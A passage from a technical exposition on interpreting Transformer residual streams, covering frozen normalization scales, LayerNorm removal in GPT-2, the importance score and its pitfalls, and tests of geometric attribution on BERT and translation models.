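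They acknowledge that the equation "does not fully disentangle computations". The scales σ_k depend on the size of the vectors at each step, so a change in one early block would change the factors that multiply every other term. The blocks also read one another's outputs.

The feed-forward term is the hardest to decompose because it is nonlinear. The other terms are linear if the scales, means and attention weights are treated as fixed numbers. Mickus and colleagues tested whether BERT's feed-forward blocks are almost linear in practice, which would have allowed f to be expanded too. They fitted the best linear map from each block's input to its output on nearly 900,000 tokens of English text from the European Parliament, but it left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

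### The error of a frozen scale

A frozen scale gives the exact sum for the actual forward pass. It gives only an approximation when we use it to predict the effect of removing a term, because the removal would also change the scale.

Suppose the pre-norm toy model has a final RMSNorm with a gain of 1 and a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, with unembedding vectors u_A = (1, 0) and u_B = (0, 0.5). The final stream is again (3, 4), so the logits before normalization are 3 for A and 2 for B. Dividing both by the stream's RMS, 3.54, gives a logit difference of 0.283 in favor of A.

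Suppose we remove the second attention block's output, a^2 = (−1, 0), and keep m^2 fixed. In the real model, the feed-forward block would respond to the change. The stream becomes (4, 4), and the difference before division rises to 4 − 2 = 2. With the frozen scale, we would predict a difference of 2/3.54 = 0.566 after division. But the root mean square of (4, 4) is 4, so the actual difference is 2/4 = 0.5. The frozen scale overstates the effect of a^2 by about 30%.

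The same calculation for all five terms gives:

| Term | Share of the logit difference with a frozen scale | Effect of the term when we recompute the scale |
|---|---|---|
| x^0 | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| a^1 | −0.141 | −0.217 |
| m^1 | 0.141 | 0.087 |
| a^2 | −0.283 | −0.217 |
| m^2 | 0.283 | 0.283 |

The shares in the middle column add up to 0.283, the actual logit difference. The effects in the last column add up to only about 0.22, so they don't divide the prediction among the terms. (The two columns agree for x^0 and m^2 only because removing either one happens to leave a difference of zero, which no divisor can change.)

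A component can affect the prediction even when its frozen-scale share is zero. The whole update of layer 1, a^1 + m^1 = (1, 2), adds 1 to both logits before division, so its share of the logit difference is zero. It makes the toy model less confident only by making the final vector longer. Without the update, the stream would be (2, 2), with a root mean square of 2, and the logit difference would be 0.5 instead of 0.283.

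*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) documents a related effect in trained models. Removing an attention head tends to shorten the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and amplifies the remaining logits. With all later components held fixed, recomputing the divisor instead of freezing it recovered a significant part of the lost logit difference. Removing m^1 from the toy also shortens the stream. Removing a^2 has the opposite effect because that output points against the rest of the stream, so the stream is longer without it.

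Whether freezing the scale is a mistake here depends on what one wants to measure. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) recommends freezing the divisor when computing gradients, on the grounds that ordinary gradients include this compensation and so underestimate a component's importance. That makes sense if the aim is to credit a component with what it wrote, but predicting the effect of deleting it requires including the compensation.

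Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error of the frozen-scale estimate in GPT-2 Small. For every attention head, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, recomputed the last normalization and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. They compared that change with the frozen-scale estimate on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average error was 49% of the average effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). These figures are for single logits. The error for differences between logits could be quite different, because a new divisor rescales all logits together and part of that change may cancel in the softmax. Still, an error this large is a good reason not to read much into small differences between heads.

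### Removing LayerNorm from trained models

If the divisor were the same for every text, the error would disappear. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced each σ in GPT-2 Small with a constant equal to its average over 16 prompts. This is a much bigger change than freezing the scale for an analysis, which still uses the divisor from each forward pass.

Replacing all 25 normalizations at once broke the model beyond repair, so Heimersheim replaced them one at a time, training the model for a few steps after each replacement to let it adapt. The order was the normalizations before the feed-forward blocks, then those for queries and keys, then those for values, then the final one. The first token of a text and the end-of-text marker have much larger standard deviations than other tokens, so Heimersheim used a separate constant for them until near the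 end. The procedure used about 500 million tokens and took about two hours on one GPU.

The best model without LayerNorm had a cross-entropy loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct token) of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorm. On the Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a 0.05 increase in loss is comparable to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, fell from 30.0% to 29.5%, but guessing would score 25%, so it had little room to fall.

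Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. An early version failed on the larger models, so they added a penalty that pushes the standard deviations at different positions toward a common value. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, replaced the step-by-step schedule with a single gate g. Each normalization outputs g times its usual result plus 1 − g times a fixed linear map, and g falls smoothly from 1 to 0 in all of them at once. Their comparison on OpenWebText gives these losses:

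| GPT-2 size | LayerNorm kept | All removed, Baroni and colleagues | All removed, Kanavalau and colleagues | All but the final one removed, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 | 3.058 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 | 2.755 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 | 2.628 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 | 2.514 |

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* also found only a small increase in loss, 0.0087, after removing all 25 normalizations from a model of GPT-2's size with a different attention function. The averages can hide rare failures, though. On the Pile, Baroni's version of GPT-2 XL had almost the same median loss as the original, but its mean loss was 130, against 2.44 for the original, because it was wildly overconfident on a few sequences.

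Kanavalau and colleagues explain why the final normalization is harder to remove than the others. With it, doubling e leaves the logits unchanged, so training can't reduce the loss by making e longer. Without it, lengthening e increases the logits, which reduces the loss once the correct token is ahead. In the toy model, doubling (3, 4) leaves the probability of A at 0.57 with normalization but raises it from 0.73 to 0.88 without. To limit this growth, Kanavalau and colleagues add a penalty that holds the length of e near a fixed target. Removing only the inner normalizations is more stable, but the logits still depend on the final normalization's changing divisor, so dividing them among components would still require a frozen scale.

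In Baroni's fully LayerNorm-free version of GPT-2 Small, the gap between the frozen-scale estimate and the recomputed effect was 0%. This follows from the algebra, since with a constant divisor the two calculations are the same. What it says about the original model is less clear, because the training changes the model's internals. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but in the LayerNorm-free version it stayed between about 300 and 500. The new model was also more confident: the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose to 0.034 from about 0.019. (The paper prints 0.0019, which lies outside its own confidence interval.)

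Baroni's results give one reason to doubt Heimersheim's claim that the common practice of treating LayerNorm as linear "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". Heimersheim based this claim on the finding that a model can do without LayerNorm. Earlier work had identified "confidence neurons" in the last feed-forward block, which have large output weights but affect all logits about equally. Such a neuron has little direct effect on the probabilities, but it can lengthen the final vector and so shrink every logit, as layer 1 does in the toy model. Replacing the activations of three of these neurons with their averages raised the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the LayerNorm-free version. So in the original model, the divisor affects predictions in a way that a frozen scale leaves out. The abstract of the 2025 paper concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a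 substantial role in language modeling", but the conference version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claimed only that it is not essential for comparable performance.

Removing LayerNorm also did not improve attribution patching, a method that uses gradients to estimate how the prediction would change if one replaced an activation inside the model. Baroni and colleagues found that its errors were about as large without LayerNorm, which many researchers had blamed for them. A change to an activation also passes through all the later attention and feed-forward blocks, which are still nonlinear.

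## Scoring a component by its alignment with the final representation

The decomposition gives each component a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. To compare components, we need to reduce each vector to a single number, such as how much of the final representation e it supplies. In the toy model, e is again (3, 4), the residual stream before the final normalization. In BERT, e is the output of the last normalization.

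### The importance score

Mickus and colleagues ask two things of such a measure. It should depend on whether a term t points in a similar direction to e, and on how large t is compared with e. They propose a normalized dot product:

importance score of t = (e · t)/|e|²

where |e| is the length of e.

Other formulas also meet these two requirements, such as the cosine multiplied by the square of the norm ratio |t|/|e|. This one differs from them in being additive, which means that the score of a group of components is the sum of its members' scores. An additive score that also doubles when t doubles must be the dot product of t with some fixed vector. If the score may depend only on lengths and angles, that vector must lie along e, the only direction given. If e must also score 1 against itself, the vector is e/|e|².

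The score also has a simple geometric meaning. Split t into a multiple of e and a remainder p perpendicular to e:

t = s e + p, with e · p = 0

Taking the dot product of both sides with e gives e · t = s|e|², so s is the importance score. In the toy example, m^2 = (2, 2) = 0.56 × (3, 4) + (0.32, −0.24), so its score is 0.56.

The scores of all terms add up to 1 because the terms add up to e:

Σ_t (e · t)/|e|² = e · (Σ_t t)/|e|² = (e · e)/|e|² = 1

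This holds for any way of splitting e, including splits into heads, neurons or source positions. A frozen scale doesn't affect the scores either, because it divides e and every term by the same number.

### Cosine, length and their product

Multiplying and dividing the score by |t| separates it into two factors:

(e · t)/|e|² = cos(e, t) × |t|/|e|

Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, point out this identity in a footnote. For their study of translation models they report the cosine and the norm ratio separately. In the toy model the values are:

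| Term | Vector | Cosine with e | Norm ratio | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x^0 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| a^1 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| m^1 | (1, 1) | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| a^2 | (−1, 0) | −0.6 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| m^2 | (2, 2) | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Each layer update is (1, 2) and scores 0.44, so the scores of the two layers and the embedding add up to 0.44 + 0.44 + 0.12 = 1. The cosines add up to 2.78 and the norm ratios to 1.45, so neither column gives the components' shares of e.

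Cosine ignores a vector's length. The two feed-forward blocks have the same cosine although the second writes a vector twice as long, and even a negligible vector such as (0.03, 0.04) would have a cosine of 1. The embedding and the second attention block have the same norm ratio although their vectors are exact opposites, because the norm ratio ignores direction.

The product combines length and alignment, so a short, well-aligned term can get the same score as a long one that is almost perpendicular to e. The embedding (1, 0) scores 0.12, and so would (5, −3), which is longer than e and has a cosine of only 0.10. The score leaves out each term's perpendicular part p because e has no part perpendicular to itself, so these parts must cancel in the final sum. But before they cancel, an intermediate block may have used the perpendicular part of an earlier output.

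The importance score also counts a term's agreement with itself. Since e contains t,

e · t = |t|² + t · (the sum of the other terms)

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so the second part of its score is close to zero. Its score is still positive, at about the square of its norm ratio. For example, a random vector with a norm ratio of 0.3 would have a score of about 0.09 and a cosine of about 0.3. A component is therefore positively aligned with the rest of the sum only if its cosine exceeds its norm ratio. In the toy model, m^2's score of 0.56 consists of 0.32 from its own length and 0.24 from its alignment with the other terms.

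A component can also score high even if removing it would not change the prediction. Suppose e = (3, 4) were the sum of two components, each equal to (1.5, 2). Each would score 0.5 because it supplies half of e. Removing one would halve e's length but keep its direction, so a final RMSNorm would produce the same output.

### Negative scores and cancellation

A negative score means that a term points against the final representation. Lengthening a term by a small percentage changes the length of e by that percentage times the term's score. In the toy, lengthening m^2 by 1% lengthens e by about 0.56%, while lengthening a^2 by 1% shortens e by about 0.12%.

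A negative score doesn't mean that the component's output was wrong. By canceling the embedding, the toy's second attention block helped determine the direction of e while reducing its length.

Because some scores can be negative, others can exceed 1. If e = (3, 4) were the sum of (6, 8) and (−3, −4), the scores would be 2 and −1. The scores still sum to 1, but a score of 0.3 can safely be called "30% of the representation" only when there is little cancellation between components.

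Adding up scores can completely hide cancellation. Together, the toy's two attention blocks write (−1, 1), which scores 0.04, the sum of 0.16 from the first block and −0.12 from the second. The larger vectors (30, 40) and (−30, −40) score 10 and −10 individually but 0 as a group.

Even without grouping, the scores don't reveal two opposed terms if both are perpendicular to e. The vectors (40, −30) and (−40, 30) are each ten times as long as e, and both score 0. Reporting norm ratios next to the scores would expose this pair. If the norm ratios add up to much more than 1, much of what the components write cancels in the sum.

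### Choosing the target of comparison

The same calculation works with other vectors in place of e, and researchers have used several. The toy model shows how much the choice matters, because its two layers add exactly the same vector, (1, 2):

| Target | Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final representation | importance score in e | 0.44 | 0.44 | How much of the finished vector did the layer supply? |
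| Running state x^l | importance score in x^l | 0.75 | 0.44 | How much of the stream at that depth did it supply? |
| Layer's own input | 1 − cos(x^(l−1), x^l) | 0.29 | 0.01 | How far did it turn the stream? |
| Unembedding vector of A | u_A · (a^l + m^l) | 1 | 1 | How much did it raise A's logit, before normalization? |

Several papers compare whole states with the final state, rather than single terms as Mickus and colleagues do. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) computes the cosine between each layer's features and the last layer's. In DeiT-S, a Transformer for image recognition, this cosine rose with depth and tracked the accuracy of predictions made from each layer. Part of the rise is automatic, because the last state has a cosine of 1 with itself and neighboring states share most of their terms.

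The step at each layer of such a curve doesn't measure that layer's contribution. In the toy, both layers add the same vector, but the cosine of the stream with e goes from 0.6 to 0.99 to 1, so layer 1 would get 0.39 and layer 2 only 0.01. The importance score of the stream goes from 0.12 to 0.56 to 1, and each step of 0.44 is the score of that layer's update.

Distance to the final state can be misleading in a different way. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, write r for the length of a state x divided by the length of e, and c for the cosine between them:

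|x − e|²/|e|² = r² + 1 − 2rc

If r = 2c, this distance stays at 1 as c rises from 0 to 0.5, while the state's importance score, rc, also rises from 0 to 0.5. Mudarisov and colleagues found that in the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the stream became better aligned with its final state while the distance hardly changed. A distance-based measure would score those layers' contributions near zero.

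Comparing a component with the running state, meaning the stream at the component's own depth, measures how much of the next block's input came from that component. By importance score, the toy model's first attention block supplies half of the stream just after it writes, but only 0.16 of the final vector. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) uses this kind of target for Llama 3.1 70B and measures norm ratio and cosine separately.

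Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use a distance instead. With |v|₁ for the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v, the closeness of a term t to a state z is

max(0, |z|₁ − |z − t|₁)

divided by the total of this quantity over all the terms of z. They apply it to each feed-forward output and the state just after it, on the assumption that a large contribution means the model is drawing on stored knowledge. Together with two measures of direction, the closeness helps decide whether a model should answer a question or abstain. Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers given were correct, the best result among the methods compared. That result is for the combination, so it doesn't tell us how good the closeness measure is alone. The maximum also discards opposition. In the toy, the state after the second attention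 block is (1, 2), and a^2 has a closeness of 0 to it, where its importance score would be −0.2.

The target can be more local still. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, apply the importance formula inside an attention block. The terms are the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight and the output matrix, and the target o is the output of one head or of the whole block. With ṽ_j for the value vector from position j after the output matrix, the score of that position is

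α_ij × |ṽ_j|/|o| × cos(o, ṽ_j)

so the attention weight becomes one of three factors. A token can receive most of the attention and still contribute little, because its value vector is short or points away from the others. The first token of a text is often such a case.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the formula on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two sets of texts. They ranked tokens by the absolute value of the score, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. Compared with rankings by attention weight alone or by attention weight times length, removing the top tokens hurt predictions more and removing the bottom tokens hurt them less. This held for every model and removal rate, which is good evidence that direction adds information beyond length, at least within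 attention. The main comparison leaves out "sink" tokens, such as the first one, which receive a lot of attention and whose removal hurts the other rankings disproportionately.

A common way to find layers that could be deleted is to score each layer by one minus the cosine between the stream before and after it, on the assumption that a layer that barely turns the stream does little. This score falls very quickly as the layer's update becomes small relative to the stream. If an update is perpendicular to the layer's input and a tenth as long, the cosine is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995, and the layer scores 0.005. *Deja Vu* (2023) found this pattern in the OPT family of language models. Each block's update was nearly perpendicular to its input, but the input was so much longer that the cosine between the stream before and after the addition was still close to 1.

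So such a block will score almost zero even if nearly everything it writes is new. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compared the measure with the loss of accuracy after removing each layer and found that it over- or underestimated a layer's relevance in more than 90% of the cases studied. Removing a layer with a score near zero can reduce accuracy from perfect to zero.

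**The predicted token.** The last row of the table compares a component with one row of the unembedding matrix, so it measures the component's effect on one logit. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) uses this target to weight layers when shortening chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. For a chain of T tokens and a correct answer a, the weight of layer l is

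w_l = (1/T) Σ_t (x_t^l − x_t^(l−1)) · u_a

with negative values replaced by zero. The method scores every token of the chain separately in each layer, and these weights determine how much each layer counts in the token's overall score.

A component's output can align with the final representation even when it favors a token other than the predicted one. In the toy model with tokens A and B, the first attention block has an importance score of 0.16, but its output raises only the logit of B, the less likely token.

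### Directions that all tokens share

In many Transformers, vectors from unrelated texts point in broadly similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Mickus and colleagues suggest that BERT's bias term c is partly responsible, since it pushes every output toward the same region of the space. They connect their work to earlier studies of anisotropy by Ethayarajh (2019) and by Timkey and van Schijndel (2021). The shared direction may also be concentrated in a few very large entries, which Timkey and van Schijndel call "rogue dimensions".

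Either can dominate the importance score. If the toy model had a third dimension and a new component wrote (0, 0, 12) at every position of every text, the final vector would become (3, 4, 12), with a length of 13. The new component would score 144/169, or 0.85, although it carries no information about the text. The score of m^2 would fall from 0.56 to 0.08, although its output is unchanged.

Mudarisov and colleagues give a formula for the effect on cosines. Suppose a state has a cosine of b with the shared direction, its final state has a cosine of ρ with it, and a is the cosine between what remains of the two after removing that direction. The cosine between the state and its final state is then

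bρ + √((1 − b²)(1 − ρ²)) × a

If b and ρ are both 0.9, this equals 0.81 + 0.19a. Two states with nothing in common except the shared direction would then have a cosine of 0.81.

To find out how much of the alignment is specific to a text, Mudarisov and colleagues compared states with the final states of other texts. They ran six models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,024 passages of 256 tokens each. At every layer they counted how many of the other 1,023 final states were closer to the current state than its own final state was. From the first layer on, a state was on average closer to its own final state than to the average alternative. But in five of the six models, hundreds of alternatives were closer than the state's own final state over much of the network, by ordinary distance. Closeness to e in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has settled on this particular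 e.

Their analysis also suggests a contrastive version of the score. When a component adds t to the stream, its effect on the preference for e over another final state e′ is

t · (e/|e| − e′/|e′|)

Anything that e and e′ share drops out of the difference. With e = (3, 4, 12) and e′ = (4, 3, 12), the constant vector (0, 0, 12) scores exactly 0, the first attention block's (0, 1, 0) scores 1/13, and the embedding's (1, 0, 0) scores −1/13. The result depends on which e′ we choose, and one update can favor e over some alternatives but not others. Mudarisov and colleagues observed this when they measured competitors by cosine. New ones kept appearing even in layers where the total number of competitors was falling. They prove that this can't happen if the stream moves in a straight line toward e, so the components must also be writing vectors that point in other directions.

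### Centering

A more general remedy is to subtract averages. Run the model on many texts, compute the average t̄ of each term and the average ē of the final representation, and use

(e − ē) · (t − t̄)/|e − ē|²

The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so the centered terms add up to e − ē and their scores still add up to 1. A component that writes the same vector for every text gets a score of 0. In the three-dimensional example, if the other five terms average zero over the texts, centering restores their original scores.

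Usually they won't average zero, and the scores will change. With the input (0, 1) in place of (1, 0), the original two-dimensional toy model writes only one further vector, (−0.5, 0) from the second attention block, and ends at (−0.5, 1). Centering on these two inputs changes the scores for the first as follows:

| Term | Original score | Centered score |
|---|---|---|
| x^0 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| a^1 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
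| m^1 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| a^2 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| m^2 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Two inputs are too few for real use because their centered vectors are exact opposites, which gives both inputs identical scores. A larger sample avoids this, but the scores still depend on which texts it contains.

Centering also changes the score from a measure of what produced the vector to a measure of what made it different from the average vector. A component that writes a large constant vector will have a centered score of 0, even if it is essential to the model. Centering doesn't help with a very large entry that varies from text to text. One could divide each entry by its standard deviation over the sample, and the scores would still add up to 1. But the model computes with the original entries, so the new scale would need a justification.

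### The choice of scale

The original scale is not as natural as it looks. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of every vector in the toy's final sum by 2, which amounts to a gain of (2, 1), and halve the first coordinate of each unembedding vector to compensate. The final vector becomes (6, 4), and the unembedding vectors of A and B become (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The logits are still 3 and 2, so no prediction changes, but the scores do:

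| Term | Score before the change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| x^0 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| a^1 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| m^1 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| a^2 | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| m^2 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The embedding used to rank below the first attention block and now scores three times as high.

This problem comes up whenever a normalization has unequal gains, because we can take e before or after the gains. In Mickus and colleagues' decomposition of BERT, folding the last normalization's gains into the next weight matrix would change the importance of all four terms, including the 23% they report for the biases, but not the predictions. LayerNorm's mean subtraction also matters, because it can remove an output that scored positively before the normalization.

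The score can mislead because the dot product of e and t counts every direction equally, while the unembedding matrix does not. In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) used the matrix's singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions) to measure how strongly it responds to different directions in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B. The smallest 5% were much smaller than the rest, and setting them to zero made a negligible difference to token prediction. A component can therefore write in roughly 180 to 200 directions with almost no direct effect on the logits. Hu and colleagues also found that hidden states in later layers had stronger features in these directions. They call the directions a "reasoning subspace" and use them to detect false answers, but that label is an interpretation. The singular values show only that the unembedding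 matrix barely responds to these directions. Whatever the directions represent, a component that writes in them can still get a high importance score.

One way around the choice of scale is to apply the formula to logits. Replace e by the list of all its logits before normalization, and each term by the list of its contributions to them. In the toy, e becomes (3, 2), x^0 becomes (1, 0) and a^1 becomes (0, 0.5), with scores of 0.23 and 0.08. Gains can't affect these numbers, because moving a gain from one place to another leaves every logit as it was. (They match the scores in the right-hand column above because that version's unembedding vectors happen to be perpendicular and equally long.)

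This score still has a flaw, since adding the same amount to every logit changes it but not the probabilities. Subtracting the mean from each list first fixes this. The list for e is then (0.5, −0.5), the embedding scores 1 and the first attention block scores −0.5. With only two tokens, these scores are the components' shares of the logit difference between A and B.

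## Tests of the geometric scores on BERT and translation models

Mickus and colleagues devised the importance score to measure which kinds of component contribute most to BERT's output. They also trained classifiers on separate terms of the sum, and the highest-scoring terms were not always the most useful. Mickus and Vázquez later examined whether retraining the same model from a different random initialization changes such measurements.

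### Where BERT's output comes from

The BERT study used the 12-layer base model and 10,000 English sentences from the European Parliament, the same sample used for the linear fit of the feed-forward blocks. Mickus and colleagues split each layer's output into the four terms derived earlier (input, attention, feed-forward and biases) and scored each term against that output. A score at layer 6 therefore measures a term's share of layer 6's output, not of the final representation.

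The input term dominates at first but falls to 0.045 at the last layer. Attention averages at most 0.3 in every layer and is usually only slightly above the biases. The feed-forward term is 0.4 or more in most layers. At layer 11 the biases are the largest of the four terms, so they supply at least a quarter of the vector there. They make up as much as 0.23 of the final output. Since the four terms sum to 1, the feed-forward term must make up at least 0.42 of the final output.

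Mickus and colleagues warn the many researchers who study only attention that it accounts for just 30% of the output, and question how it can then explain what the model does. But this figure measures only attention's direct contribution. Any information about other words in a feed-forward block's output also came through attention at some point. In the toy model, the first feed-forward block scores 0.28 and the first attention block only 0.16, although the feed-forward block would have produced nothing without the attention block's output.

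Mickus and colleagues note that BERT's post-norm design probably also affects the comparison, because feed-forward outputs go through fewer normalizations than attention outputs. The gap between the two might be quite different in a pre-norm model.

They repeated the measurement on two fine-tuned models, which are versions of BERT trained further on a narrower task. One labels named entities such as people and places, and the other answers questions about a passage. In both, the input and the biases supply much less of the output than in the original. Their scores correlate well with the original's in the lower layers and less well in the higher ones, and the attention term's scores change most. The named-entity model differs mainly from layer 8 onward, while the question-answering model already differs in the attention term of layer 1. The two fine-tuned models' scores don't correlate highly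 with each other either, so these shares can differ considerably even between models that started from the same weights.

### What a classifier can read from each term

To find out what the terms are useful for, Mickus and colleagues used the task BERT was trained on. They selected 15% of the tokens, replaced 80% of those with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. The task is to recover the original token at each selected position from BERT's output vector there.

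They tested every combination of the four terms with either BERT's own output projection, which had received only the full sum in training, or a new linear classifier trained on that combination alone. They trained each new classifier five times and averaged the results. The table also includes two other tasks, described below. Scores are percent accuracy, except for named entities, which use F1 (a combination of precision and recall, also out of 100).

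| Term | Share of BERT's output | Masked words, BERT's own readout | Masked words, new classifier | Word senses | Named entities, original BERT | Named entities, fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.045 | 3.08 | 15.06 | 58.09 | 13.25 | 12.83 |
| Attention | at most 0.30 | 39.64 | 49.28 | 66.68 | 32.91 | 39.28 |
| Feed-forward | at least 0.42 | 1.36 | 53.77 | 64.62 | 30.76 | 38.68 |
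| Biases | up to 0.23 | 4.44 | 9.72 | 57.32 | 5.07 | 9.98 |
| All four | 1 | 57.33 | 55.69 | 65.95 | 32.30 | 38.52 |

With BERT's own readout, the feed-forward term gets only 1.36% of the masked words right, although it is the largest part of the output. Always answering "the" would get about 6%. A new classifier recovers 53.77% of the words from the same term, almost as many as from the full vector. So the term contains the information, but BERT's readout can't use it without the other terms.

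The feed-forward term alone has an accuracy of 1.36%, and adding the biases raises it to 48.78%. Without the biases, adding the feed-forward term to the attention term lowers accuracy from 39.64% to 22.20%.

A simple mechanism could explain why a nearly constant vector makes so much difference. Take the toy model's two tokens, with the unembedding vectors u_A = (1, 0) and u_B = (0, 0.5), and suppose the bias term is (4, 0) for every text. Let the feed-forward term be (3, 10) for one text and (0, 10) for another. The sums are (7, 10) and (4, 10), which give logits of 7 and 5 for the first text and 4 and 5 for the second, so the model predicts A and then B. The feed-forward term alone gives 3 and 5, then 0 and 5, so the readout would choose B both times, even though this term has importance scores of 0.81 and 0.86. The bias term only sets how large the feed-forward term's first coordinate must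 be for the model to predict A. The feed-forward term contains everything needed to tell the texts apart, and a new readout could do so by doubling the weight on the first coordinate.

The order of importance even depends on how one uses the same readout. We can rank the terms by their share of the output, by their accuracy alone, or by how much accuracy falls when they are missing from the full sum:

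| Term | Share of BERT's output | Accuracy alone | Loss of accuracy when missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.045 | 3.08 | 0.16 |
| Attention | at most 0.30 | 39.64 | 7.92 |
| Feed-forward | at least 0.42 | 1.36 | 22.10 |
| Biases | up to 0.23 | 4.44 | 24.88 |

The feed-forward term comes first by share, last by accuracy alone and second by loss. A large geometric share therefore doesn't tell us what the model's own readout can use. (Leaving a term out of the finished sum is also different from ablation, because the later layers don't run again.)

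The new classifiers have the opposite weakness, since they can use information that BERT's readout ignores. For example, the input term scores 15.06%, but a classifier could get about 14.8% by copying the 10% of tokens that were left unchanged and guessing "the" for the masked ones. The bias term's 9.72% is more surprising. Only the normalization scales and means make that term vary from text to text, so they must carry some information about the missing word. Mickus and colleagues infer that the length of BERT's vectors is at least partly meaningful.

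At a masked position, the input embedding contains only the mask symbol and the position, so any information about the missing word in the feed-forward term must have arrived through attention. The feed-forward term's 53.77% therefore does not show that BERT could do without attention.

### Word senses and named entities

For a task that depends on meaning, Mickus and colleagues used SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators marked the sense of each word. The classifier must choose between the senses of a word such as "bank". Always choosing the most frequent sense would be right 57% of the time, and choosing at random would be right 24% of the time.

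Attention scores highest here among the single terms, at 66.68% compared with 64.62% for the feed-forward term. The standard deviation over the five runs is 0.24 points for attention and 0.14 for the feed-forward term, so the gap is unlikely to come from chance in training the classifiers. The order is the same with a method that trains no classifier and assigns each word the sense most common among its five nearest neighbors. That method scores 64.07% with the attention term and 62.45% with the feed-forward term.

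Leaving out the feed-forward term, the largest part of the full vector, slightly improves the results on this task, from 65.95% to 66.69% with classifiers and from 63.94% to 64.44% with neighbors. The input and bias terms barely beat the most-frequent-sense baseline with classifiers and fall below it with neighbors, as expected, since they contain almost no information about the context.

The named-entity results are harder to interpret because the dataset is smaller (46,469 training examples, compared with 142,642 for word senses), its user-generated text is noisy, and some classifiers failed to train properly. With attention, feed-forward and biases together, four of the five runs on the original BERT scored between 31.7 and 34.0, but the fifth scored 13.6.

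Mickus and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward term might be superfluous for this task, but the evidence is fairly weak. Attention is ahead by 2.2 points in the original BERT but by only 0.6 in the version fine-tuned for named entities, which is less than the standard deviation of either result. Fine-tuning had a clearer effect. It raised the average score of every combination that includes attention or feed-forward outputs by about 5 to 10 points, but did not improve the score of the input term alone.

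Mickus and colleagues retrained the classifier in each of their five runs but kept the same fixed BERT model underneath. The runs therefore can't show whether the output of another BERT, trained in the same way, would divide similarly among its components.

### Retraining a translation model

Mickus and Vázquez tested this with six models that translate into English. Three translate only from Russian, learned from 5 million sentence pairs, and differ only in their random seed, which determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. The other three also learned from other Slavic languages (33 million pairs), from Indo-European languages (58 million), or from a still larger set (76 million). They trained each model for 72 hours on four GPUs and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They ran all their tests on the same 19,425 Russian-English sentence pairs.

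Mickus and Vázquez argued that if geometric scores explain how a model works, the scores should depend on the training data but not on the seed, differ between uses of a model, and change consistently when translation quality changes.

These models have an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. A decoder layer contains two attention blocks, one for the translation so far and one for the encoder's output. Mickus and Vázquez decomposed the decoder's output in two ways:

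- The sublayer decomposition has five terms: input, source attention, target attention, feed-forward and biases. It is the BERT decomposition with attention split in two.
- The token decomposition has three terms, for whatever originates in the source sentence, in the translation so far, and in the biases.

The token decomposition has to divide the feed-forward outputs among these origins, but the nonlinear function prevents this. Mickus and Vázquez therefore use a method Oh and Schuler proposed in 2023, which replaces the function with its tangent at the actual input. In the toy model, the first neuron computes max(0, p + q − 1) and receives (1, 1), the sum of (1, 0) from the embedding and (0, 1) from the attention block. The tangent there has a slope of 1, so the embedding and the attention block each get (1, 1), and the neuron's bias of −1 gets (−1, −1). The three parts add up to the correct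 output, (1, 1), but this division holds only for this input.

For each term, Mickus and Vázquez computed the norm ratio and the cosine with the decoder's output. They tried the importance score in preliminary experiments but left it out of the paper for simplicity.

### Two ways of decoding

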